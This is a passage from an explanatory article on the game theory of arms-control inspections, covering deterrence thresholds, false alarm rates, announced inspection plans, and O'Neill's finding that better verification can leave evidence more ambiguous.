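With g = 0.5 and l = 3, this limit is one seventh, or 14 per cent. If either side's mistrust is higher, two normal states will both be aggressive even though both would prefer peace. This happens even if everybody knows that one of them is normal, because that state will still arm out of mistrust of its rival, and the rival will arm because it expects this.

These payoffs can also describe a fearful state's reasons for cheating on an arms agreement. If the other side is cheating too, a secret violation raises the fearful state's payoff from −3 to 0, a gain of 3. If the other side is complying, the violation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.5. When it gives a probability of m to the other side's cheating, its expected gain from an undetected violation is

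d = 3m − 0.5(1 − m).

By contrast, a greedy state in this example gains 3 from an undetected violation whatever the other side does. Either state is assumed to lose 1 if inspectors catch it.

| Probability m that the other side is cheating | Threshold for the fearful state | Threshold for the greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | no inspection needed | 0.75 |

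When the fearful state can see that the other side is complying, its temptation to cheat shrinks and eventually disappears, but the greedy state's doesn't. The table probably understates the effect of fear because it keeps the loss b fixed. A state that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose by breaking it, so its gain ratio at m = 0.5 may be higher than in the example.

An inspector can therefore lower the detection probability it needs by opening its own side to inspection. Jervis similarly argued in 1978 that inspection can ease the security dilemma if each side is ready to cooperate when it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers, so states feel less need to arm in advance, though even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival won't develop aggressive aims later. Breaking a large agreement into small steps has a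 similar effect, because each side can check on the other after every step and loses little if the other defects.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also analyse a version in which one state moves first and the other sees what it did before replying. The first state has a reason for restraint, since a normal rival that sees peaceful behaviour will answer in kind. Let π now be the probability that the second state mistakes a peaceful act for an aggressive one, and suppose a normal second state responds to every apparent act of aggression with aggression. With l = 3, restraint is worthwhile for the first state if its mistrust is below 25 per cent when π is 0, below 17 per cent when π is 0.1, and below 6 per cent when π is 0.2.

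Accurate observation of the other side's behaviour nearly doubles the level of mistrust at which peace can hold, compared with the 14 per cent limit when both sides move at once. With a 20 per cent probability of false alarms, however, a fearful state that follows this strategy can tolerate less mistrust than if neither side saw anything before acting. Inspections meant to reassure therefore need a low false alarm probability, while deterring a greedy state depends mainly on a high detection probability.

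Whether reassurance lowers the target depends on how likely the rival is to be greedy. Suppose the tolerated risk is 5 per cent and the rival is greedy with probability 3 per cent and otherwise the fearful type from the table. The inspector can disregard the greedy type because its probability is below the tolerated risk, so reducing the fearful state's m from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the target from 0.56 to 0.17. If the probability of greed is 10 per cent, the same reduction leaves the target at 0.75. People who accept the spiral model and those who accept deterrence theory can therefore agree on every technical fact about the inspections and still recommend very different standards.

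Evidence on how common the two types are is mixed. In his 1991 essay, Jervis found it hard to name even one inadvertent war, meaning one that both sides would have wanted to undo immediately after it started by returning to the previous peace. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a model in which each side acts once that spirals between two security-seeking states are probably a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the rivals meet repeatedly, because a misreading that only one side knows about can lead to long periods of conflict between states that both want peace.

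Beliefs about a rival's type can change a great deal. According to survey evidence Jervis cites, 36 per cent of American military officers in the mid-1970s considered Soviet motives primarily defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. In 1991, Jervis attributed the recent success of arms control less to technology or clever ideas than to changes inside the Soviet Union under Gorbachev. Such a change lowers the detection probability an agreement needs, even if sensors do not improve.

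A state can also try to show its type through restraint. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, models an arms race in which neither state knows whether the other is greedy or security-seeking. He finds that an arms build-up can make others more afraid even if nobody is psychologically biased. States that are weak, or that an arms race or war would harm greatly, are especially likely to hold back to signal that they are benign. The restraint has to carry some military risk, because a greedy state would gladly copy a concession that carried none.

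Mistaking an insecure state for a greedy one, or the reverse, is harmful. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state is a harder problem because measures meant to deter it can make it more insecure. Britain made the mistake of treating a greedy state as a benign one in the 1930s. Jervis argues that its policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany content with the status quo, but Hitler's Germany was not content with it.

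An inspector has an easier choice than a government deciding how many missiles to build. More inspection discourages a greedy state from cheating and doesn't necessarily threaten a fearful one, unless the inspectors learn things that would help in an attack. If inspection is cheap and not very intrusive, the inspector can plan for a greedy state without being sure it faces one.

### When the loss is uncertain too

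The loss b depends largely on how other governments respond, so the inspector is often unsure of it too. How this uncertainty affects the target detection probability depends on whether the rival is equally unsure.

Suppose the rival gains 4 from an undetected violation. If inspectors catch it, it loses 7 under a harsh response from other governments and 1 under a mild one, and the two responses are equally likely. If the rival can't predict the response either, it weighs its gain against the average loss of 4. Its gain ratio is then 1, and a detection probability p just above 0.50 deters it.

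Now suppose the rival knows which response to expect, perhaps because a powerful ally has promised to block sanctions. Its threshold is 4/11 (0.36) if it expects a harsh response and 4/5 (0.80) if it expects a mild one. An inspector that doesn't know about the ally's promise has to aim for 0.80 unless it will accept an even chance of facing an undeterred rival.

Averaging is therefore right only for a loss that the rival can't predict. Even then, the inspector should average the losses, not the gain ratios. The gain ratios in the example are 0.57 and 4, and their average of 2.29 implies a target of 0.70. That is more than the inspector needs if the rival is unsure of the response, and too little if the rival knows that the response will be mild.

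Uncertainty about the gain and uncertainty about the loss add up when the rival knows both. If the gain and loss are independent and log-normal, the gain ratio is also log-normal, and the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the variances of the log gain and log loss. Standard deviations of 1.2 for the log gain and 0.9 for the log loss give the σ of 1.5 used above, since 1.2² + 0.9² = 1.5².

Suppose the parties to an agreement fix the response to a violation in advance, so that everyone knows the loss, which equals the former median. Then σ falls to 1.2, and at a 5 per cent risk the target falls from 0.92 to 0.88. A predictable response reduces the detection probability needed, even if it is no harsher than the earlier typical response.

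Assuming that gain and loss are independent may be too optimistic, however, because states with much to gain from a forbidden weapon may be isolated ones with little trade or goodwill left to lose. With a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of gain and loss, σ rises to 1.82 and the target to 0.95. States that combine a large gain with a small loss determine the target, so an inspector that studies gain and loss separately will tend to underestimate it.

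Rivals can also differ in how well they hide a violation. McCann and Dahan (2025) study a game in which an adversary hides illegal items across several locations, and neither side knows exactly what resources the other has. Their inspector tries to maximise the damage value of the items it finds, so the game doesn't yield a deterrence threshold. Hidden resources still matter for deterrence, however. Inspections that would catch a careless violator with probability 0.9 and a skilful one with probability 0.6 will deter only the careless one if both have a gain ratio of 2. The inspector then needs a joint belief about skill and gain, because F alone no longer determines the risk.

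### Offenders who differ

Economists who study law enforcement have long worked with distributions of gains, because police deal with many different people. Their distributions describe how gains vary across a population, not one inspector's uncertainty about a single rival. If 5 per cent of drivers remain undeterred, a few people speed every day, whereas an inspector who accepts a 5 per cent risk with one rival has an agreement that will probably hold but may fail completely.

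In the standard theory, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work, deterrence depends on the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size (Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci, 2021).

Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, use this approach for a population whose gains follow a distribution G. A person with gain g offends if g exceeds pT, where T is the penalty, so the share of offenders is 1 − G(pT). Offenders in their model keep the gain even when caught, so in the inspection game's notation d = g and b = T − g, and the deterrence threshold is g/T. Anyone whose gain exceeds the penalty will offend even if detection is certain.

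The same could be true of a treaty. If inspectors find a half-built weapons plant, other governments may be able to stop the project before it is of any use, but if they find a finished arsenal, the violator may keep much of its gain, and the penalty alone has to outweigh that gain. If an inspector believes there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival would keep a gain larger than the penalty even if caught, inspecting more can't reduce the risk of cheating below 8 per cent. The inspector would need earlier detection or a larger penalty.

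Differences among offenders also make detection figures hard to interpret. Suppose gains from offending are spread evenly between zero and the penalty. If the detection probability p is 0.2, 80 per cent of people offend and inspectors catch 16 per cent of the population. They catch the same share if p is 0.8, when only 20 per cent offend. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that an authority that sees only the number of detections, and pays its inspectors accordingly, can't induce them to choose the higher p, because they can deliver the same number with less work at the lower one. In this example, inspectors will never raise p above 0.5, at which half the population offends.

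Raising the penalty may not solve the problem. A heavier penalty deters more people at any given p, but it also lowers the highest p that the authority can get from its inspectors. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that a heavier penalty increases offences for some distributions of gains. Inspectors who care strongly about preventing offences will monitor intensely without a reward. Paying them for each detection can make them monitor less, so that there are more offenders to catch.

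When police lack the resources to keep the detection probability p high everywhere, they may do better by concentrating their effort. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) that intermittent periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and they find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

The two types from earlier show why this can work. Suppose nine drivers in ten have a gain ratio of 0.25 and the tenth has a gain ratio of 9. A p of 0.53 every day deters only the low-gain drivers. With the same total effort, the police could set p just above 0.90 on about 47 per cent of days and just above 0.20 on the rest. Low-gain drivers would then obey every day, and high-gain drivers would obey on the high-p days, provided they could tell which days those were.

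A treaty inspector usually can't deter cheating by concentrating inspections in certain periods, as police can with speeding. A driver in a hurry on Monday gains nothing by waiting until Tuesday to speed, but a state that wants a secret weapon can often wait. If it can see when inspections are light, it will start then, and intense inspections during the rest of the year will deter it only if they can still uncover what it has already built.

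## Does announcing the inspection plan help when the rival's type is unknown?

The detection targets worked out so far assume that the rival knows the inspection plan and that the inspector carries it out. But an inspector that expects compliance may prefer to skip the inspection. Even if visits cost nothing, it may want to skip them to avoid false alarms.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an inspection accuses a compliant inspectee with probability α, and each false alarm costs the inspectee f and the inspector e. In this section, p is the probability that a single inspection detects a violation, and the inspector can also choose not to inspect. An inspectee that expects an inspection now gets −fα on average by complying, and d(1 − p) − bp by violating. Avenhaus derives the condition for compliance, which in terms of p is

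p > (d + fα)/(b + d).

The threshold is higher than before because a false alarm can still harm an inspectee who complies. The difference is usually small. If d equals b and a false alarm hurts the inspectee half as much as a real detection, an α of 0.05 raises the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.51, and an α of 0.20 raises it to 0.55.

False alarms matter more for the inspector's own incentives, because they rule out certain compliance as an equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the inspectee violates just often enough to make inspecting worthwhile. If v is the probability of a violation, an inspection costs the inspector (1 − v)eα in false alarms. It also saves vp(c − a), because it turns some missed violations into detected ones. Setting the two equal gives

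v = eα/(eα + (c − a)p).

Suppose the inspector loses 100 from a missed violation, 20 from a detected one and 10 from a false alarm, with α at 0.05 and p at 0.9. Then eα is 0.5, (c − a)p is 72, and v is 0.5/72.5, or 0.7 per cent.

The inspectee's payoffs do not appear in the formula, so doubling its loss b would leave v at 0.7 per cent, much as heavier fines left the number of offenders unchanged in the earlier examples. Halving the inspector's loss from a false alarm would roughly halve v. The inspectee's payoffs determine the probability that the inspector checks. If f is zero, that probability is r/((1 + r)p), which is 56 per cent for a gain ratio of 1 and reaches 100 per cent for a gain ratio of 9. An inspectee with a higher ratio violates even if it is certain of an inspection.

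### Maschler's announcement

Maschler assumed that the inspector can announce its mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee has no similar option, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break its word.

The inspector announces how likely inspections are but not when they will happen. Von Stengel describes using a "roulette wheel", or another device with verifiable odds, to determine in each period whether an inspection takes place. The inspectee knows the odds but has to choose whether to cheat before it learns the result.

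Dresher's game with two periods and one visit shows how much an announcement can achieve. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a missed violation and 0.5 from a detected one, while the inspectee gains 1 from a missed violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector visits in the first period with probability one third, with or without an announcement. By von Stengel's formulas, without a binding announcement the inspectee violates in the first period with probability two thirds, and the inspector loses 0.67 on average.

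If the inspector announces the same odds and has to keep to them, the inspectee complies in the first period. It violates in the second only if the inspector has already used its visit, which happens one time in three, so the inspector's average loss falls to 0.33. The inspectee's expected gain is one third in both versions, so commitment helps the inspector without making the inspectee worse off. However, it can't prevent a violation after the last visit.

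The announced odds of inspection make complying and violating equally attractive, so it is not obvious why the inspectee complies. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would do what suits the inspector, and noted that the inspector could otherwise get almost the same result by inspecting slightly more often. Von Stengel credits Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir with a stronger argument, from their 1991 paper *Inspector leadership with incomplete information*. If the inspectee violated when indifferent, the inspector would want to raise the odds slightly, but a smaller increase would always be better, so no plan would be best. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which the indifferent inspectee complies.

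### Choosing a false alarm rate

In Avenhaus's version, the inspector always inspects and announces its false alarm probability α. A more sensitive alarm raises both α and p. The inspector prefers any α that deters cheating to one that doesn't, because even a guaranteed false alarm is less bad for it than a detected violation. Among the values that deter, it prefers the lowest, so it announces the α at which the inspectee is just willing to comply.

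The table shows these rates for a test whose measurement errors follow a bell curve and which detects 90 per cent of violations when α is 5 per cent. The rates are calculated on the assumption that false alarms do the inspectee no harm.

| Gain ratio r | Detection probability needed | False alarm probability to announce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 10% |
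| 99 | 0.99 | 27% |

With a fixed instrument, then, the inspector pays for deterring high-gain rivals by accusing more innocent ones.

Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors in practice use conventional values of α, such as 0.01 or 0.05. When they wrote, nobody had applied the method of choosing α by announcement, because it requires knowing both players' payoffs. With the test in the table, an α of 0.01 deters rivals with gain ratios up to about 2.6, and an α of 0.05 deters those with ratios up to 9. An inspectorate that picks one of these values is therefore choosing which rivals to deter, even if it never discusses their gains.

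Some rivals will cheat whatever inspection plan is announced. In Avenhaus and Krieger's model of a violation whose gain grows until detection, any false-alarm probability α above some minimum deters cheating if the gain is modest compared with the loss from being caught. For larger gains, α must also stay below a maximum. A compliant operator risks a false accusation at the interim visit, but one that has already started cheating does not, so very frequent false alarms make honesty less attractive. If the gain is larger still, no value of α deters cheating.

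Inspectors often repeat a test many times, and the announcement then has to cover the whole series. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that if the timing of an alarm doesn't affect anybody's payoffs, only the overall probabilities of a false alarm and a miss matter. The overall α to announce then has to meet the same condition as in a single test. Twelve independent monthly tests with an α of 1 per cent each give an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in the year. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, the inspector would have to announce a monthly α of about 0.4 per cent.

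If early detection is worth more than late detection and the tests continue indefinitely, the inspector can instead compare the average time until an alarm under compliance with the average time until an alarm under violation. Statisticians already use these averages for practical problems.

### When the gain is unknown

Announcing a plan still works in principle when the inspector doesn't know the rival's type. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a player who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well in equilibrium as it would if both sides moved at the same time. The result covers games with finitely many actions. A game with finitely many types can be written in that form by treating each rule the rival could follow, such as "violate only if the gain is large", as a single strategy.

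When the belief about r is smooth, it no longer matters what an indifferent inspectee does, because the probability of meeting an exactly indifferent type is zero.

However, the inspector can no longer aim for full compliance at the lowest α. It has to choose which types to deter, as in the quantile rule, and fatter tails now lead to more accusations against honest inspectees. With the test in the table and a tolerated risk of 1 per cent, the inspector needs an α of 3.6 per cent under the earlier exponential belief and 15 per cent under the log-normal one.

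The inspector in this example again has losses of 100, 20 and 10, an α of 0.05 and a p of 0.9 per inspection, and the inspectee loses nothing from a false alarm. Without an announcement, the inspector is willing to skip some inspections only if the chance of a violation is no higher than 0.7 per cent. If the chance is higher, it inspects every time.

Under the exponential belief with a median gain ratio r of 1, the inspector checks 97.5 per cent of the time. The overall detection probability is 0.88, which deters every type with a gain ratio up to about 7.2. The probability of a higher ratio is 0.7 per cent, which is the chance of a violation that keeps the inspector indifferent. An inspector that knew that r was 1 would face the same chance of a violation but check only 56 per cent of the time.

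Under the log-normal belief with the same median and a σ of 1.5, the inspector would have to deter gain ratios up to about 40 to bring the chance of a violation down to 0.7 per cent. With a p of 0.9, it can't deter any ratio above 9, even by checking every time. It therefore always checks, and still faces about a 7 per cent chance of a violation.

The next table keeps the median at 1 and increases the inspector's uncertainty step by step.

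| Belief about r | How often the inspector checks | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1 | 56% | 0.7% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.5 | 86% | 0.7% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.75 | 96% | 0.7% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 100% | 1.4% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 100% | 7% |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 100% | 14% |

At first, greater suspicion leads only to more inspections. Once the inspector is checking every time, at a σ of about 0.9, further suspicion leads to a higher chance of a violation. Before that point, an outsider could not tell from the violation rate alone that the inspector had become less sure of its rival.

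Under the exponential belief, an inspector that can commit to a plan does best by announcing that it will inspect every time. This lowers the chance of a violation from 0.7 to 0.2 per cent and the inspector's average loss from 0.69 to 0.55. The inspector must be bound to the plan to achieve this. When only 0.2 per cent of rivals violate, an inspection adds 0.50 to the loss through false alarms and removes only 0.14, so an inspector free to change its mind would start skipping inspections.

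Under the log-normal belief with a σ of 1.5, promising to inspect every time doesn't help, because the inspector would do so anyway. An inspection saves it 5.1 on average and costs less than 0.5. But it can gain by committing to a more sensitive alarm. If it announces an α of 10 per cent instead of 5, p rises to 0.95 and the chance of a violation falls from 7 to 2.5 per cent. Its average loss, including the extra false alarms, falls from 2.5 to 1.6.

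This promise, too, is hard to keep. Once the more sensitive alarm has deterred most of the high-gain types, better detection reduces the inspector's losses by only 0.10 per inspection, while extra false alarms increase them by 0.49. An inspector that could secretly reset the alarm would return it to about 5 per cent. The benefit comes almost entirely from the types that comply because they believe the announcement.

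Assuming that false alarms do the inspectee no harm makes little difference here. If each one did half as much harm as a real detection, the highest gain ratio at which an α of 10 per cent deters cheating would be 18 instead of 19.

### Rivals that would cheat in different places

When each type is described by a single gain ratio, the types can be ranked by it, and a plan that deters one type also deters every type with a lower ratio. This no longer holds when the inspector has to divide its effort among several sites and different types would cheat at different ones. Computer scientists call such a problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 introduced the idea of a leader that commits first. Versions called security games are used to help plan patrols. The defender commits to a random schedule, and an attacker of unknown type studies it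 before picking a target.

Suppose an inspector can visit only one of two sites, a laboratory and a factory, and a visit reveals any violation at that site. One possible rival wants a new weapon design. Its gain ratio is 1 at the laboratory and 0.25 at the factory, so it complies if the inspector visits them with probabilities of at least 0.50 and 0.20. The other possible rival wants a stockpile. Its gain ratios are 0.25 at the laboratory and 3 at the factory, so it complies if the probabilities are at least 0.20 and 0.75.

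To deter both types, the inspector would have to visit the laboratory with probability 0.50 and the factory with probability 0.75, which is more than one visit can provide. The inspector's best plan for deterring the design-seeker is to visit each site with probability 0.50. The stockpile-seeker then cheats at the factory and is caught half the time, for an average loss of 60 with the payoffs used above. If the inspector instead deters the stockpile-seeker by visiting the factory with probability 0.75, the design-seeker cheats at the laboratory and escapes three times in four, for an average loss of 80.

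The inspector should therefore deter the design-seeker if it thinks the probability of facing that type is above 3/7, or 43 per cent, and deter the stockpile-seeker otherwise. Near that threshold, a small change in its belief leads the inspector to move a quarter of its effort from one site to the other.

A computer can solve such a game by going through every combination of responses by the rival types, finding the best visit probabilities that would lead to each combination, and choosing the best result. Finding the probabilities for one combination is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Here there are nine combinations, because each of the two types can comply, cheat at the first site or cheat at the second. With ten types and twenty sites there are almost 17 trillion, so practical methods have to rule out most combinations without solving a linear program for each.

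### When waiting is better than announcing

Von Stengel and Zamir compare an inspector that commits with one that moves at the same time as its rival. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, consider a third possibility, in which the enforcer sees the offence before deciding how hard to investigate. Avenhaus and colleagues had argued that only the inspector can lead, since an inspectee that means to cheat can't credibly announce it. Leshem and Tabbach reply that an offender can lead without an announcement, by committing the offence.

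In Leshem and Tabbach's model, catching the offender undoes part of the harm, so the enforcer has a reason to investigate even without a prior commitment. An announced policy has to apply the same effort to every offence, large or small. If the enforcer instead waits and matches its effort to the amount stolen, thieves have a reason to steal less. They find that waiting is better for the enforcer when the sanction is low enough, because announced enforcement then deters little. Committing is better when the cost of extra enforcement rises slowly.

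The argument depends on the enforcer seeing the offence before acting, as with an oil spill. An inspector looking for a secret weapons programme can't adjust its effort to the size of a violation it hasn't found. The argument applies better after a breach has come to light, when governments have to decide how thoroughly to investigate it.

### Would the inspector carry out the plan?

One objection to all these announcements is that the inspector may not follow through. When the inspector in Avenhaus's model knows its rival's payoffs and commits to the right α, the rival complies with certainty. Every alarm is then false, and both sides know it. The inspector still has to make the accusation and accept the resulting loss, because if it dismissed alarms on the assumption that nobody would dare cheat, deterrence would collapse.

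Uncertainty about the rival's type makes this less absurd. In the log-normal example with an α of 10 per cent, about one alarm in five is genuine, so an inspector that takes alarms seriously isn't acting against its own beliefs. It would still prefer a less sensitive alarm.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) describe the same tension in regulation in *Relational Enforcement*, where an authority that trusts a firm has little incentive to keep watching it. In the early 2000s, the US Federal Aviation Administration began relying more on manufacturers to certify their own aircraft, partly to save money. By 2018, Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation attributed them largely to "grossly insufficient oversight".

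One reply is that inspectors often can't depart from an announced plan. Avenhaus and Okada report that in various international safeguards systems, the inspector already announces its procedures first. An inspector with a fixed budget and number of visits, like the IAEA, also isn't tempted to save money by cancelling one. Wagner and Knoepfle add two ways to make random inspections credible. The authority can have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, and it can publish records that outsiders can check against the announced odds.

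An inspector that no outside body can bind to a plan may still follow it to protect its reputation. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, an agent works to stay compliant and reports its own lapses because it expects future inspections. If the inspector skips an inspection, the agent concludes that inspections have stopped and gives up trying to comply. The inspector keeps inspecting to avoid this, so full compliance is possible without formal commitment.

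For this to work, the agent has to be able to notice a missed inspection. That is easy on a fixed schedule, but an agent that expects random visits can't tell whether the authority skipped a visit or none was due. Wagner and Knoepfle therefore find that an authority without commitment can't gain from randomising, and that it spends more on inspections than one that can commit to random visits. Predictable visits deter in their model because compliance changes slowly, so an agent that has neglected it can't count on recovering before the next visit. Such visits would do little against a violation that the agent can start after one visit and clear away before the next.

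A treaty can also bind inspectors to make visits more easily than it can bind governments to act on their reports. If a rival expects other governments to dismiss half of all genuine alarms, an inspection with a detection probability of 0.9 deters it no better than one with a probability of 0.45. The highest gain ratio that the inspection deters then falls from 9 to about 0.8.

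## What should an inspector conclude from suspicious evidence?

A government that was confident beforehand that its rival would not dare to cheat may sensibly blame the instrument for an alarm. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, models an inspector who reasons this way and a rival who expects this reasoning. The inspector knows everything about the rival except how much it would gain by cheating.

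The paper was a reply to American officials who wanted treaties that left no doubt about Soviet compliance. In 1981 Eugene Rostow, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, promised verification provisions that would make ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill thought this was the wrong aim. In his model, a better verification system can leave the inspector less sure of what a suspicious finding means.

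### Evidence in degrees

A tremor can look slightly or very much like an explosion, so the inspector has to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. Each standard of evidence has a false alarm rate, α, and a hit rate, the chance of accusing an inspectee that has cheated. If a violation counts as detected only when the inspector makes an accusation, the hit rate is the detection probability p.

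The identification curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every standard of evidence the inspector could choose. It runs from (0, 0), where the inspector never accuses, to (1, 1), where the inspector always does. Its slope at each point is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely evidence that just meets the standard is after a violation than after compliance. The curve is steep at first, when the inspector acts only on the strongest evidence, and flattens as the inspector accepts weaker evidence. The curve for a worthless test is a diagonal line, and the curve for a perfect test rises vertically to (0, 1). One test is better than another if its curve lies above the other's.

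Two governments that use the same seismographs have the same curve, but the more suspicious one will choose a point further along it. Seismologists can draw the curve from records of earthquakes and past explosions, although nobody was trying to hide those explosions. With softer evidence, such as intelligence reports, experts have to estimate the probabilities. O'Neill suspects that curves based on such estimates are more useful for clarifying ideas than for making decisions.

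### How the two sides' choices fit together

In the model, the inspectee learns its gain and decides whether to cheat. The inspector then sets its standard of evidence, looks at the evidence and decides whether to accuse. The table translates O'Neill's symbols into the ones used so far.

| Quantity | O'Neill's notation | Notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm probability | x | α |
| Detection probability (hit rate) | f(x) | p = h(α) |
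| Inspectee's gain from an undetected violation | A − b | d |
| Inspectee's loss from a detected violation | b − d | b |
| Inspectee's loss from a false accusation | b − c | f |
| Inspector's loss from a detected violation | t − y | a |
| Inspector's loss from a missed violation | t − z | c |
| Inspector's loss from a false accusation | t − w | e |
| Inspector's belief | H, over the gain A | F, over the gain ratio r |

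By Avenhaus's condition for compliance when false alarms are possible, the inspectee cheats if its gain is above

d = (bp − fα)/(1 − p).

If false accusations do the inspectee no harm, as in both of O'Neill's numerical examples, dividing by b gives the cutoff gain ratio

q = p/(1 − p).

This is the basic deterrence threshold, solved for the gain ratio instead of the detection probability. Types above q cheat, so the probability of a violation is v = 1 − F(q).

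On a smooth curve, the inspector's best standard is the one at which accepting slightly weaker evidence would save as much on missed violations as it would cost in false accusations:

v(c − a)h′(α) = (1 − v)e.

In other words, the inspector should accuse when the probability of a violation, given the evidence, is above e/(e + c − a).

For example, suppose that p = √α (an invented curve), that the gain ratio is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that c − a equals e. If the inspector chose an α of 0.04, p would be 0.20 and the cutoff 0.25. Three quarters of types would then cheat, and the inspector would do better to accuse on any evidence. If the inspector chose an α of 0.25, p would be 0.50 and no type would cheat, so the inspector would do better never to accuse. At an α of about 0.13, p is 0.37, the cutoff is 0.58 and 42 per cent of types cheat, and neither side would gain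 by changing its strategy.

O'Neill proves that his model always has exactly one such point. If the inspector accuses more readily, the cutoff rises and cheating becomes less likely, so the inspector wants stronger evidence before accusing.

### How a better indicator can leave more doubt

O'Neill's first example uses an indicator with two readings, "guilty" and "innocent". The gain ratio is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The inspector loses 1 if it detects a violation or makes a false accusation, and 2 if it misses a violation, so it accuses if a violation is more likely than not.

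| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" reading after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" reading after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Cutoff gain ratio | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Probability of a violation | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

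The improved indicator cuts cheating by more than three quarters, yet after it reads "guilty", the rival is as likely to be innocent as guilty. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation after a reading are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A "guilty" reading multiplies the odds by 1.5 with the original indicator and by 7.6 with the improved one, so the new evidence is about five times as strong. But the odds beforehand have fallen by a factor of almost nine, from 1.14 to 0.13, because a rival is unlikely to cheat when it is watched well.

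The inspector acts on only 62 per cent of the improved indicator's "guilty" readings, so its overall detection probability, p, is 0.47. If it acted on all of them, p would be 0.76 and nobody with a gain ratio below 3.2 would cheat. No type in the example has a ratio above 1, so nobody would cheat at all, every "guilty" reading would be false, and the inspector would stop believing them. If it could commit to acting on 66 per cent of them, it would deter every type.

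With the original indicator, the inspector accuses after every "guilty" reading and after about 3 per cent of "innocent" ones, for a p of 0.32. The inspector would do just as well by accusing every time without looking at the indicator. Its average loss is 1.00, compared with 0.23 with the improved indicator.

O'Neill distinguishes ambiguity, which is doubt about the facts, from ambivalence, which is doubt about what to do. Both increase when the indicator improves. Accusing after a "guilty" reading raises the inspector's average payoff by 0.26 with the original indicator, but not at all with the improved one. A government that chose the system that made its decisions feel clearer would therefore choose the original, which is worse.

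### How a better test can increase cheating

In O'Neill's second example, the better indicator reads "guilty" after 46 per cent of violations instead of 44 per cent, and after 10 per cent of compliant behaviour instead of 20 per cent. Even so, the probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent.

The figures are for an inspector that considers failing to accuse a cheat ten times as bad as accusing an innocent inspectee. It accuses if the probability of a violation is above about 9 per cent. With the original indicator, it accuses after every "guilty" reading and after about 5 per cent of "innocent" ones. An "innocent" reading from the new indicator is stronger evidence of innocence, so the inspector almost never accuses after one. The inspector's false alarm rate falls from 23.8 to 10.3 per cent, but its hit rate also falls, from 46.7 to 46.2 per cent, which is enough to tempt a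 few more types of inspectee to cheat.

The new indicator makes the inspector no better or worse off overall, because the inspector's loss from the extra violations cancels its gain on false alarms. O'Neill reports that both sides prefer the indicator, but his totals for the inspector add the loss from missed violations instead of subtracting it.

Some systems particularly suit a cautious inspector. O'Neill describes a seismic network whose operators drill for radioactivity whenever a tremor looks suspicious. Drilling almost eliminates false alarms but doesn't help detect explosions that the network misses.

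Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, had already found several such "paradoxes of information". Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) found another in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a study of cyberattacks. In their example, the attacker's gain from an attack is a third of its loss from retaliation. The defender sees suspicious signs after three quarters of attacks, and also a quarter of the time without an attack. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50 per cent sure there was an attack, and in equilibrium the attacker strikes with probability one quarter.

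The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. Finding the code proves guilt. But suspicious signs without the code are now weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have revealed the code. The defender retaliates after such signs one time in three instead of two times in three, and the probability of an attack rises to one third. If attacks are harmful enough, the extra information leaves the defender worse off.

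Baliga and colleagues also prove that reducing false alarms, with everything else about the signals unchanged, never weakens deterrence if the defender never retaliates when it sees nothing unusual. O'Neill's second example does not meet that condition, because his inspector is so afraid of missing a violation that it accuses after some "innocent" readings. In that example, halving the indicator's false alarms would by itself raise cheating from 12.5 to 13.8 per cent. Few treaty inspectors would accuse after an "innocent" reading, so Baliga and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to real agreements.

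### A flash over the ocean

In 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash of light near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear explosion. Some commentators suspected a test by South Africa, or perhaps Israel. The sea there is especially rough, which makes it an unlikely place for a test, but a state might choose an unlikely place to avoid suspicion.

In O'Neill's model, if cheating becomes less worthwhile whether or not the inspector accuses, fewer types of rival cheat, and the inspector should require more evidence before accusing. The rough sea therefore counts in favour of innocence, even though a rival may try to exploit that reasoning.

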